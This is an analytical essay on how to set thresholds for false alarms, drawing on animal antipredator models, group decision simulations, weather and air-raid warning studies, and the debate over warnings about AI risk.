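Death from other causes complicates the result further. Trimmer and colleagues set a target of 3 units and added a background risk that the animal can reduce only by reaching the target sooner. The best threshold then fell at first as predators became more common, and later rose. McNamara and Trimmer's simpler model shows the same pattern. With a 5% chance of death from other causes at each step, the best false-alarm rate is about 1% when predators are present on 1% of steps, rises to about 10% when they are present on a quarter of steps, and falls to 6% when they are present on 60%.

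When predators are very rare, even a fairly loud noise is probably harmless, and fleeing from it only prolongs the animal's exposure to disease and accidents. When they are somewhat more common, the same noise is better evidence of danger, and the animal still has plenty of chances to recover what it loses by fleeing. When they are very common, it would lose too much by continually fleeing.

Trimmer and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the conventional prediction is "thoroughly misleading". They accept that some background mortality is probably always present, and their own U-shaped result shows that the conventional prediction is correct on the left side of the U. In the simpler model, the curve turns when predators are present on about 25% of steps if the background risk is 5%, and on about 15% if it is 1%. Which side of the turn a real animal is on depends on quantities that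 few biologists have measured.

### Animals that live with danger

Biologists had reached a similar prediction through different reasoning. Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, proposed the risk allocation hypothesis. An animal has to divide feeding and defence between safer and more dangerous times. If dangerous times are short and rare, it can devote them almost entirely to defence and eat later. If they are long or frequent, it has to feed during some of them, so it should defend itself less at those times. When the danger passes, it should stop defending itself and eat as much as possible. Lima and Bednekoff warned that laboratory studies may exaggerate animals' everyday caution, because researchers often keep animals in safety and then expose them to a brief threat.

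Several field and laboratory studies fit the hypothesis. *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto, 2010) describes elk that were less vigilant in winter where wolves threatened them more often. Experiments with cichlid fish have consistently supported the hypothesis, but only one of two closely related crayfish species behaved as predicted.

Habituation can produce the same behaviour for a different reason. An animal that repeatedly meets a harmless stimulus may learn that it is harmless, whereas risk allocation applies to an animal that still regards the threat as real but would lose too much by reacting every time. Wolves do kill elk, so habituation is unlikely to explain the elk's behaviour. Researchers can also test between the two explanations by exposing animals to one threat and then measuring their response to a different one. In a study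 of blackbirds in city parks, researchers approached the birds on foot and with a radio-controlled vehicle, which the birds had not met before. They concluded that habituation and risk allocation both contributed to the birds' tameness.

*The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009) reviewed the experiments and found only mixed support for the hypothesis. Support tended to be stronger in studies that gave animals more time to learn how dangerous their surroundings were. We would expect this if the effect depends on persistent danger, because an animal must live with a danger for some time before it can know that the danger will last.

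Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, tried to meet this condition with 373 snails in 64 tanks. From hatching until the snails were 28 days old, half of the tanks regularly received an extract of crushed snails, which signals that a predator is feeding nearby, and the other half received plain water. Meuthen then added either extract or water to each tank and counted the snails that crawled out of the water, as they do to escape predators. Among snails raised with plain water, 6.9% were out of the water after water was added and 12.5% after extract was added. Among those raised with the extract, the shares were nearly the same, at 10.5% and 10.3%.

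These figures combine the tanks that received extract with those that received only water, and Meuthen found no evidence that a dangerous upbringing weakened the response to the extract in particular. He suggests that the snails may have treated the opening of the lid as a threat. Both the hypothesis and the forager models explain reduced caution by the need to eat, but the snails had unlimited food, so the experiment did not test that explanation.

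Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish* (2024), Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues exposed zebrafish to the scent of injured zebrafish 15 times over five days. A day later, these fish reacted fearfully to the smell of rainbow trout, which they had never met, while fish from safe tanks did not react. According to the review *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, animals from risky habitats are typically more afraid of unfamiliar things.

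Five days may be too short for a fish to conclude that the danger is permanent, and these fish received food twice a day, so they could hide without going hungry. Unlike with a familiar smell, the animal also has to guess what an unfamiliar one means, and a fish that has recently smelled injured neighbours has reason to guess that it signals danger. These differences might reconcile the results, but researchers suggested them after seeing the results. Testing a theory that predicts more caution under some conditions and less under others requires experiments that vary those conditions deliberately.

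The models show that how easily an animal startles is not a direct measure of how much danger it senses. Animal welfare researchers sometimes present an ambiguous signal and take a fearful response as a sign that the animal feels threatened. Trimmer and colleagues point out that an animal in constant danger might ignore the signal, while one in less danger might startle because it can do so without losing much.

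### Fifty animals watching one another

Other individuals can also change how much harm a false alarm does. In *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022) simulated groups whose members face the same possible danger and can see one another's decisions. They used a drift–diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough for a decision.

Each member begins with some private evidence, which the model treats as a number, positive if it favours danger and negative if it favours safety. This number varies randomly between members, but on average it has the correct sign. A member biased toward alarm adds a fixed amount to it, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold. The members then come together, and each one's number fluctuates until it crosses an upper boundary, at which the member decides that there is danger, or a lower one, at which it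 decides that there is none. Decisions influence those who are still undecided. If D members have chosen danger and S have chosen safety, the numbers of the others drift toward the majority at a speed of

s × (D − S),

where s is how strongly a member follows the others.

Tump and colleagues let the bias, the distance between the boundaries and how strongly individuals followed others evolve in simulated populations of 1,000 individuals over 1,000 generations. Individuals decided in groups of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and danger was present half the time. A correct decision earned 1 unit, and each second of waiting subtracted 0.05. When the two errors were equally bad, each subtracted 1 unit. In other simulations, a miss subtracted two or four times as much as a false alarm, with the average of the two losses kept at 1. At a ratio of 4, for example, a miss subtracted 1.6 and a false alarm 0.4.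 In cooperative groups, every member received the group's average payoff.

When misses were worse than false alarms, lone individuals and members of small cooperative groups evolved a bias toward alarm, as the standard rule predicts. Members of large cooperative groups evolved almost no such bias, even at a ratio of 4.

The difference comes from how decisions spread. In nearly every setting, the tendency to follow others evolved to the maximum strength the model allowed, so members mostly copied whoever decided first. This works well because members with strong private evidence start close to a boundary, so they tend to decide early and be right. A group of 50 usually includes someone with very good evidence, so even without any bias it catches most dangers and raises few false alarms.

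A bias moves all 50 starting points toward alarm. In a safe situation, someone is then much more likely to cross the upper boundary by mistake before anyone crosses the lower one, and the rest of the group follows. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and one early error can spread to everyone. In the simulations, a bias raised the share of dangers that a group caught, but it also increased false alarms, more steeply in larger groups. Large groups did better than small ones when nobody was biased, but worse when everyone was strongly biased.

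Tump and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in crowds. Their example is a Chicago club where, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, several visitors mistook pepper spray for poison gas and 21 people died in the panic. The case illustrates how one misreading can spread, but it cannot show that the attacks had lowered people's thresholds, because similar panics happened before 2001.

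### When members compete

Tump and colleagues then rewarded each individual for its own decisions instead of the group's. At every group size, competing individuals evolved a stronger bias toward alarm than cooperating ones, and they also waited for more evidence. Large competitive groups earned clearly less than large cooperative groups.

A member's decision affects its own payoff and informs everyone who has not yet decided. A biased member protects itself from a harmful miss, but its alarms are less informative to the others. It shares in the resulting damage only in a cooperative group. Tump and colleagues checked this by giving half of a group a slightly stronger bias than the rest. At the bias level that was best for the group, the more biased members earned more than the others, and they kept this advantage until the average bias was well above that level.

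Waiting creates a similar conflict. An individual does better by letting others go first and copying them, but if everyone waits, the group is slower. As groups grew, cooperative ones decided faster and competitive ones took slightly longer. Tump and colleagues compare this with the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when more people are present. They cite a study of security-camera footage in which extra bystanders made each person less likely to step in but made it more likely that somebody would.

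Competition can also keep a group stuck with poor decisions. When the penalty for waiting was five times as high, some competitive populations with groups of 50 evolved members who were strongly biased, barely waited and ignored one another. They did badly, but no member could improve the outcome alone, because a less biased member would have incurred the penalty for waiting longer and then followed the others into the same alarm.

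### What the group result depends on

The tendency to copy the first decision follows from the assumption that better-informed members decide sooner. Tump and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since the first to decide may be the most impatient member instead of the best informed. In a version of the model where members kept gathering good private evidence during the social phase, large cooperative groups did better to follow a slowly emerging majority. Earlier studies of people deciding in sequence had not found that they copy the first person to decide. In the Zurich experiment by Efferson and colleagues, seeing others' guesses had no robust overall effect. Real groups may therefore be less prone to cascades than the simulated ones. Their members may also learn to ignore someone who has often been wrong, which the model does not allow.

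The asymmetry between the two errors was also milder than a ratio of 4 suggests. A correct decision earned 1 unit, so a miss left a member 2.6 units worse off than a hit would have, while a false alarm left it 1.4 units worse off than a correct rejection. That makes the cost ratio z only about 1.9, so an individual deciding alone should respond at a probability of about 35%, not far below the neutral 50%. The simulations show that a modest asymmetry does not justify a bias in a large cooperative group, but not what would happen if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

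Tump and colleagues also did not examine rare dangers, since they only raised the base rate, from 50% to 80%. If a danger were rare, there would be a further reason for a high threshold, and a group would face many more safe situations in which a cascade could start.

### Settings for a member and for a group

A threshold that is right for a lone individual can be far too low for a member of a group, because one member's false alarm can set off everyone else. The 20-to-1 detector from the beginning, with d′ = 2, catches 84% of dangers and reacts to 16% of harmless situations. Suppose 50 such detectors monitor the same place, each with its own independent noise, and one alarm sets off all the others. The chance that all 50 stay quiet in a harmless situation is 0.84⁵⁰, or about 1 in 6,000, so the group would react to almost every harmless situation.

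To bring the group's false-alarm rate back to 16%, each detector must react to only about 0.35% of harmless situations. Each would then seem reckless alone, catching just 24% of dangers, but the group would be very cautious, because the chance that all 50 would miss the same danger is 0.76⁵⁰, or about one in a million. The group can also improve on both errors at once. If each detector reacts to one harmless situation in 5,000, the group's false-alarm rate falls to 1% and it misses about 4% of dangers.

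The group can also leave its members biased and change the rule for combining their judgements. According to Tump and colleagues, Wolf and others showed in 2013 that a group of biased individuals who vote independently should act only when the share raising the alarm exceeds a quorum set somewhere between their false-alarm rate and their hit rate, instead of simply following the majority. For example, suppose that each of 50 members catches 97% of dangers and reacts to 43% of harmless situations, like the most biased detector in the first table. If the group followed a simple majority, it would raise a false alarm in about 13% of harmless situations. With a quorum of 70%, it would almost never do so and would still catch practically every danger. But this requires everyone to judge before hearing the others, which Tump and colleagues consider unrealistic for almost all biological groups.

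These gains depend on members having separate evidence. If the 50 detectors all read the same sensor, they are right or wrong together, like a single detector. The strict setting that suited the independent group would then miss 76% of dangers, so each member should use the threshold that suits an individual. A group therefore needs to know how much its members' evidence overlaps before it can decide how cautious each member should be.

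## Whether false alarms weaken the response to later ones

An impala runs when its nervous system signals danger, but people choose whether to act on a public warning, and they may stop doing so if earlier warnings proved false. If this "cry wolf" effect is real, a false alarm wastes one response and also makes people less likely to act on the next true alarm.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign rough dollar values to the events in Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each leave their work for an hour lose $10 apiece, or $60 in total, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each does $600 of damage. The ratio of the cost of responding to the harm (R/H) is therefore 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his cries are false. The villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false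 alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

### How compliance changes the best threshold

Let q be the probability that people heed a warning. Without a warning, the expected loss is pH. With one, it is qR + (1 − q)pH. The warning therefore saves

pH − [qR + (1 − q)pH] = q(pH − R),

which is positive whenever p > R/H, whatever the value of q. If people ignore half of all warnings regardless of their record, warnings are worth half as much, but the best threshold stays the same.

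The threshold should change only if q depends on how often warnings prove false. In that case, each false alarm reduces the value of all the other warnings. The 20-to-1 detector from the first section saves about 650R in 1,000 situations if everyone responds to it. If one more false alarm lowered compliance by a tenth of a percentage point, those savings would fall by 0.65R, in addition to the R that people waste by responding to the false alarm.

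*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. If we assume, based on this, that the share of alarms people heed equals the share that are true, the best threshold for the same detector rises from a 5% probability of danger to about 28%.

| Per 1,000 situations, 50 of them dangerous | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 28% |
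|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 42 | 25 |
| False alarms | 151 | 22 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 22% | 54% |
| Total loss if people heed every alarm | about 350R | about 550R |
| Total loss if they heed the share that are true | about 860R | about 760R |

Roulston and Smith find an even larger shift in a model where every forecast probability is equally common and compliance equals the warning threshold. A 30% threshold, for example, produces 30% compliance. The best threshold in this model is about 58%, even if responding costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

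However, raising the threshold does not always help much. In Roulston and Smith's model, it reduces the expected loss by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because people then respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. The result depends on how compliance falls as false alarms increase, which they call "poorly understood". Paté‐Cornell (1986) had already included people's memory of earlier alerts in a method for setting warning thresholds, but such a method needs measurements of how people respond.

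### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on false alarms in 1984, studied their effect by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. He looked for changes in both their fear and what they did to protect themselves, since someone who has become less frightened may still take shelter. In his earlier experiments, three successive warnings preceded the shock, and participants had three minutes in which they could protect themselves at any time. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then put people under time pressure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour.

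In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms directly. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The analysis covered 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer program advised most of the students. It recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. Half of the advised students also saw the probability itself.

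| Threshold for advising salt | Share of recommendations that were false | Freezing nights caught, of 18 | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 16 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 12 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 7 | $1,042 | $997 |

The students did worst when they got the most false alarms. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on their decisions, their trust or how far they followed the advice. Telling them the probability helped more. At the 20% threshold, it saved $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often.

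Students who had only the advice did worse on average than if they had ignored it and salted every night, which would have cost $1,000. Following the 20% advice exactly would have cost $920. In an earlier version of the task, students followed the advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

This is a fairly weak test of whether reducing false alarms restores compliance. The move from 20% to 30% lowered the false share of the recommendations by four percentage points, and the highest and lowest shares were only 15 points apart. The students also paid for misses in play money, although the best performers won a few real dollars.

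### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings provide a test in which the danger is real. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio, which is different from the false-alarm rate.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings had been false alarms. The study allowed for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The result held when Simmons and Sutter measured that share over different areas and periods. Deaths are a better measure than people's memories or intentions, but the study could not observe whether the victims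 had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous in ways that the model left out.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a tornado event what they had done in response. In counties where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms, fewer people had taken shelter. According to their model, a ten-percentage-point increase in that share reduces the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

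Yet these people did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The county's actual false alarm rate did not predict their answers once the researchers controlled for other factors. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the cry wolf explanation, in which people notice false alarms and lose trust in warnings. People may learn from experience in a way they cannot report, or something else about these counties may explain their behaviour.

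Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual average for their counties was about 88%, and the guesses were unrelated to the actual figures. A county's share of false warnings did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. If anything, the odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher when that share was ten percentage points higher, and the margins of error rule out a fall as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found.

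Lim and colleagues' measure of false alarms may explain part of this conflict. Their counties had averaged only about 13 warnings in five years, so one more tornado could change a county's share of false warnings by about eight percentage points. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Such a short record may be a poor measure of what residents had come to expect, which would make a real effect hard to detect. Trainor and colleagues also interviewed people across the country soon after severe weather, while Lim and colleagues surveyed one region where the share of false warnings was very high in nearly all counties. If false alarms weaken responses mostly before the share gets that high, differences among these counties would have little effect.

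The evidence on beliefs about false alarms is also mixed. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, but another study cited by Lim and colleagues found the opposite. After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 44% said they would be more critical of them. Respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude, and were no angrier than during the warning. LeClerc likewise cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said or showed that they would do so again.

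Together, these studies are better evidence for a modest effect in some places than for a general collapse of trust. Some accounts of particular disasters claim a larger effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Birmingham weather forecaster James Spann as having "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false, but the national rate was nearly as high, so the false alarm rate cannot explain much about Birmingham in particular.

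Fear of the cry wolf effect may itself change how officials warn the public. According to Lim and colleagues, American forecasters have reduced the share of false tornado warnings since 2012, but they also detect fewer tornadoes in advance and give people less notice. One would expect this pattern if forecasters had set a stricter threshold for warning rather than gained better evidence. Mackie (2016) warns in *‘Deaf Ears’* that officials may delay warnings or play down floods and bushfires because they worry that the public will tire of them. If the cry wolf effect is small, that caution could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

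### Tiredness and distrust

People may also respond less because responding has become harder, even if they still believe the alarms. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) examines how civilians moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but the response weakened over time. An earlier version of the study, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, reports that changes in how well the alerts predicted attacks could not explain the decline. The response was weakest when people had been living under a long state of emergency.

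The researchers estimate that responses to the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of casualties, and that 8% to 15% of casualties in later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Years later, with the war still going on, Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some Ukrainians who still rush to shelters and others who ignore the sirens out of fatigue.

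In the basic rule, distrust lowers p, the probability of danger that people infer from an alarm, while tiredness raises R, the burden of responding. More accurate warnings would help with distrust, but they would do less for someone who believes the warning and cannot face another night in a cellar. That person might need a closer shelter or a shorter alert.

Hospitals use the term "alarm fatigue" both when staff lose trust in alarms and when they have too many to answer. A bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and a loose sensor may be enough to trigger it. Nurses can learn that most of these alarms need no action. But checking one patient also means leaving another, so a slow response does not by itself show that a nurse has stopped trusting the monitor's alarms.

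Some people go further and switch the alarm off. Warmack, Wise and Wolf (2012), in *Home Smoke Alarms*, report that cooking, dust and other harmless sources cause most smoke-alarm activations, and that residents sometimes disable the alarm as a result. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017) describes a fatal 1987 Amtrak collision near Baltimore, after which investigators found tape around a warning whistle in the locomotive's cab. Train crews sometimes muffled the whistle because the sound annoyed them.

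Disconnecting an alarm is worse than becoming slower to respond to it. A household that sleeps through one alarm in three still benefits from the other two, but one that removes the battery gets no warning of any fire. One evening of false alarms can therefore do more harm than a long, gradual loss of trust if it leads someone to remove the battery. Loss of trust also matters less when the alarm is loud and it is easy to check for a fire, since even a sceptical resident may look in the kitchen.

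Alarms that sound too rarely cause a different problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on with other work when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. Raising the threshold may therefore persuade people to heed the alarm but give them less reason to feel safe when it is silent. In the road-salting experiment, the 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students' decisions matched its advice no more often than chance would predict.

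### Listening to another species

Many birds and mammals flee when they hear another species' alarm call. The caller sets its threshold for calling to suit its own needs, which may differ from the listener's. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Rouse Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023), less vulnerable species seem less likely to heed the calls of more vulnerable ones. A small bird that almost any hawk can kill should call at the slightest sign of one, but a larger bird that fled every time would waste much of its day. Hornbills even distinguish between calls from the same species. They respond to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which also hunt hornbills, but not to their calls for leopards, which rarely hunt them.

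Rouse Turner and colleagues modelled when a listener should pay attention to another species' alarm calls. The listener gains most when it is about as vulnerable as the caller, faces serious threats, and is bad at spotting predators itself. They also found that calls from a well-matched species can contain more errors in total than calls from a poorly matched one. When both species are highly vulnerable, the caller gives many false alarms to avoid misses, which suits the listener too.

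A listener should therefore consider which errors a caller makes as well as how many. Ignoring frequent false alarms can be disastrous for an animal that would lose a lot by missing a real threat, even if it is sensible for one that would lose little. Likewise, a family with no sheep in Aesop's village has good reason to ignore the boy's cries. A single public warning cannot suit everyone if people face different losses.

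### Ignoring real smoke

People can also fail to respond when they have had no false alarms and the evidence is in front of them. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out questionnaires in a room, then let what looked like smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students were in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). When the other two people in the room were actors who pretended not to care, only 10% of students reported the smoke.

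One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their worry while checking how others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. This is the reverse of the cascades in simulated groups, where one member's alarm set off the rest.

Another explanation is embarrassment. Let E be how bad it feels to respond when there turns out to be no danger. Responding then has an expected cost of R + (1 − p)E, and the threshold rises from R/H to

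(R + E)/(H + E).

If H is 20R and embarrassment is four times as bad as the trouble of leaving, the threshold rises from 5% to 21%. Under the first explanation, people's beliefs change, while under the second they demand more evidence before they act. Both could be true at once, and it is hard to tell them apart from the reasons the students gave. Those who stayed tended to say that it probably wasn't smoke, which was true, but an embarrassed person might say the same.

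### The debate over a fire alarm for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, used the experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In a passage that the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) quotes, he writes that he cannot recall leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a real fire. He considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. He thinks the alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows leaving is now socially acceptable and knows that everyone else knows it too.

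Yudkowsky argued that nothing would do the same for AGI. As Grace summarises his view, people were behaving like the students in the smoke, telling themselves that things looked fine so as not to seem panicky. They also assumed that it would be obvious from some unmistakable event when to worry. He thought no such event would come before AGI itself, so people had to choose between acting on uncertain evidence and waiting until it was too late.

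Grace agrees with about half of the essay but disputes its account of alarms. She argues that even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She adds that if an alarm went off in her own house and she saw no smoke, she would feel silly standing outside and would not expect many others to join her.

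Grace proposes that alarms help by degrees. They give a cautious person a reason to act that does not depend on personal judgement, as a medical device reading does for someone whose friends think they are a hypochondriac. Evidence about AI can do the same without any single dramatic event. Someone who might feel foolish saying that AI seems frightening can point to a survey of researchers or to a system that writes code. Fear of looking foolish slows the growth of concern, but Grace expects concern to grow anyway as evidence accumulates, discussion continues, and some people risk embarrassment by speaking early.

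Grace's examples are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but weaker evidence that they will act in time. The films and anecdotes were not controlled comparisons, and Grace admits that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". Yudkowsky could accept that societies usually respond to dangers without an alarm and still argue that they often respond too late. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether concern spreads faster than the danger develops, and an experiment in a waiting room cannot settle that.

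The debate does show why a detector differs from an alarm. A detector weighs evidence, so improving it gives people a better estimate of p. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense reduces E by making it acceptable to act. If people are ignoring smoke they can all see, a better smoke sensor may not help much, but one person standing up and leaving might. If the evidence is poor, making it easier to act will mostly produce more false alarms.

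A household smoke alarm warns people of a possible fire and makes it less embarrassing to leave the building. After a run of false alarms, people can come to think a fire is less likely when the alarm sounds, and feel more foolish standing in the street. An institution that issues warnings about AI would face the same risk. Its warnings might at first make concern respectable, but concern could become embarrassing again if they repeatedly proved wrong.

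### Keeping people's trust

Stating probabilities is the remedy with the best experimental support. In the road-salting task, it improved decisions more than cutting false alarms did. It also lets each person apply their own threshold. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who only says "warning" or "no warning" has to guess what other people stand to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

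But small probabilities can make people too relaxed. In another experiment, LeClerc added a rare danger, a night at or below 0°F, which called for a special salt. The salt cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 loss, so it was worth using when the probability was at least about 17%. When the forecast gave a 31% chance of such a night, only 29% of students who saw that probability used the special salt, compared with 83% of those who saw only a temperature forecast. Another group read how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night, and 91% of them used it. But 41% of that group also used it when the chance was 10%, too low to justify the cost. The comparison with the usual odds thus made people more cautious in general without helping them tell which nights called for the special salt.

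A stated probability also needs a long record before anyone can judge it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, villagers hear that there is a 5% chance of a wolf, find none, and decide that the boy was wrong. If his estimates are accurate and the occasions are independent, the chance of seeing no wolf after 13 such warnings is about even (0.95¹³), and it falls below 5% only after 59. For a danger that could happen only once, such a record may never exist.

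Graded warnings convey some of the same information more simply. Suppose the 20-to-1 detector gives a high-level alarm when danger is at least 28% likely and a low-level one when it is between 5% and 28%. About 54% of the high-level alarms are then true, compared with 12% of the low-level ones. If people heed each level in proportion to how often it is right, the total loss falls to about 730R, from 860R with a single alarm at the lower threshold. The low-level alarm could do more good if the recommended response were easier, such as checking the news or finding the car keys, because easier responses are worthwhile at lower probabilities.

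Two levels of warning work only if people keep them separate. If false alarms at the low level also lead people to ignore the high level, much of the advantage disappears. People may also respond fully to the first sign of danger, as most of those who protected themselves did in Breznitz's experiments. Officials would then gain little by planning a milder response to the first warning.

Explaining false alarms afterwards seems sensible, but there is less evidence for it. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters had no official way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Many of their respondents cared about the reason. When asked to define a false alarm, some described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, while others described a mistake or misinformation. But these definitions did not predict whether people took shelter. LeClerc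 cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Neither study tested whether explaining a false alarm restores compliance.

A useful explanation of a false alarm would have to distinguish a bad estimate from a reasonable warning about something that did not happen. Forecasters who put the chance of a tornado at 30% may have nothing to correct when none appears, unless a faulty sensor caused the warning. Publishing the original probability and how often similar warnings had come true would let people check which explanation was more plausible.

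## The argument for many false alarms about AI risk

A run of false warnings about AI could make people stop listening, but the warnings might be worth that price if the danger is great enough. The argument for accepting them applies the reasoning behind smoke detectors to AI:

1. The signs of danger from AI are ambiguous, so nobody can respond to every real danger without also responding to some harmless situations.
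2. Failing to respond to a real danger would do far more harm than responding needlessly.
3. Responding reduces the harm.
4. The cost of responding is limited.

The four premises imply that people should respond even when a catastrophe is improbable, and should expect most of their responses to prove unnecessary. The lowest probability that justifies a response depends on the harm (H), the cost of responding (R) and how much of the harm a response prevents. People who accept the premises can still disagree about each of these quantities.

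### Big bang, low bar

Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wanted a slogan for this argument as memorable as "correlation is not causation". His title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, means that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He takes no side on how large the risk is. He argues that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concern, and that the journal could not have had the expertise to reject it with the certainty that such high stakes demand. Because wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe would be so harmful, he thinks people who raise the concern only have to show that it deserves attention, while people who want to drop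 it have to show that a catastrophe is extremely improbable.

To suggest how improbable an AI catastrophe should be, Price compares AI with other dangerous technologies. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. In 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* exploded after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. Price thinks AI should meet a much stricter standard, and proposes that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species.

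The aviation figure reflects what safety costs airlines, which may be very different from what it would cost an AI company. By the basic rule, responding at a probability of 1 in 10 million makes sense only if the harm is at least 10 million times the cost of the response. That ratio is plausible for commissioning a study, but much less so for closing down an industry. This objection does not undermine Price's conclusion, because he asks institutions to take the risk seriously and does not propose any particular restriction.

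### How probable is a catastrophe?

Several groups have recently asked experts for estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Their 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June 2026. The institute asked separately about the largest catastrophe it covered in a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and in one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers answers given by 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026.

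| Source | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die, slow AI progress | 2030; 2100 | 0.08%; 2% (median expert) |
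| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die, rapid AI progress | 2030; 2100 | 1%; 10% (median expert) |
| Institute for Security and Technology | At least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 5% or more, according to 40% of respondents |

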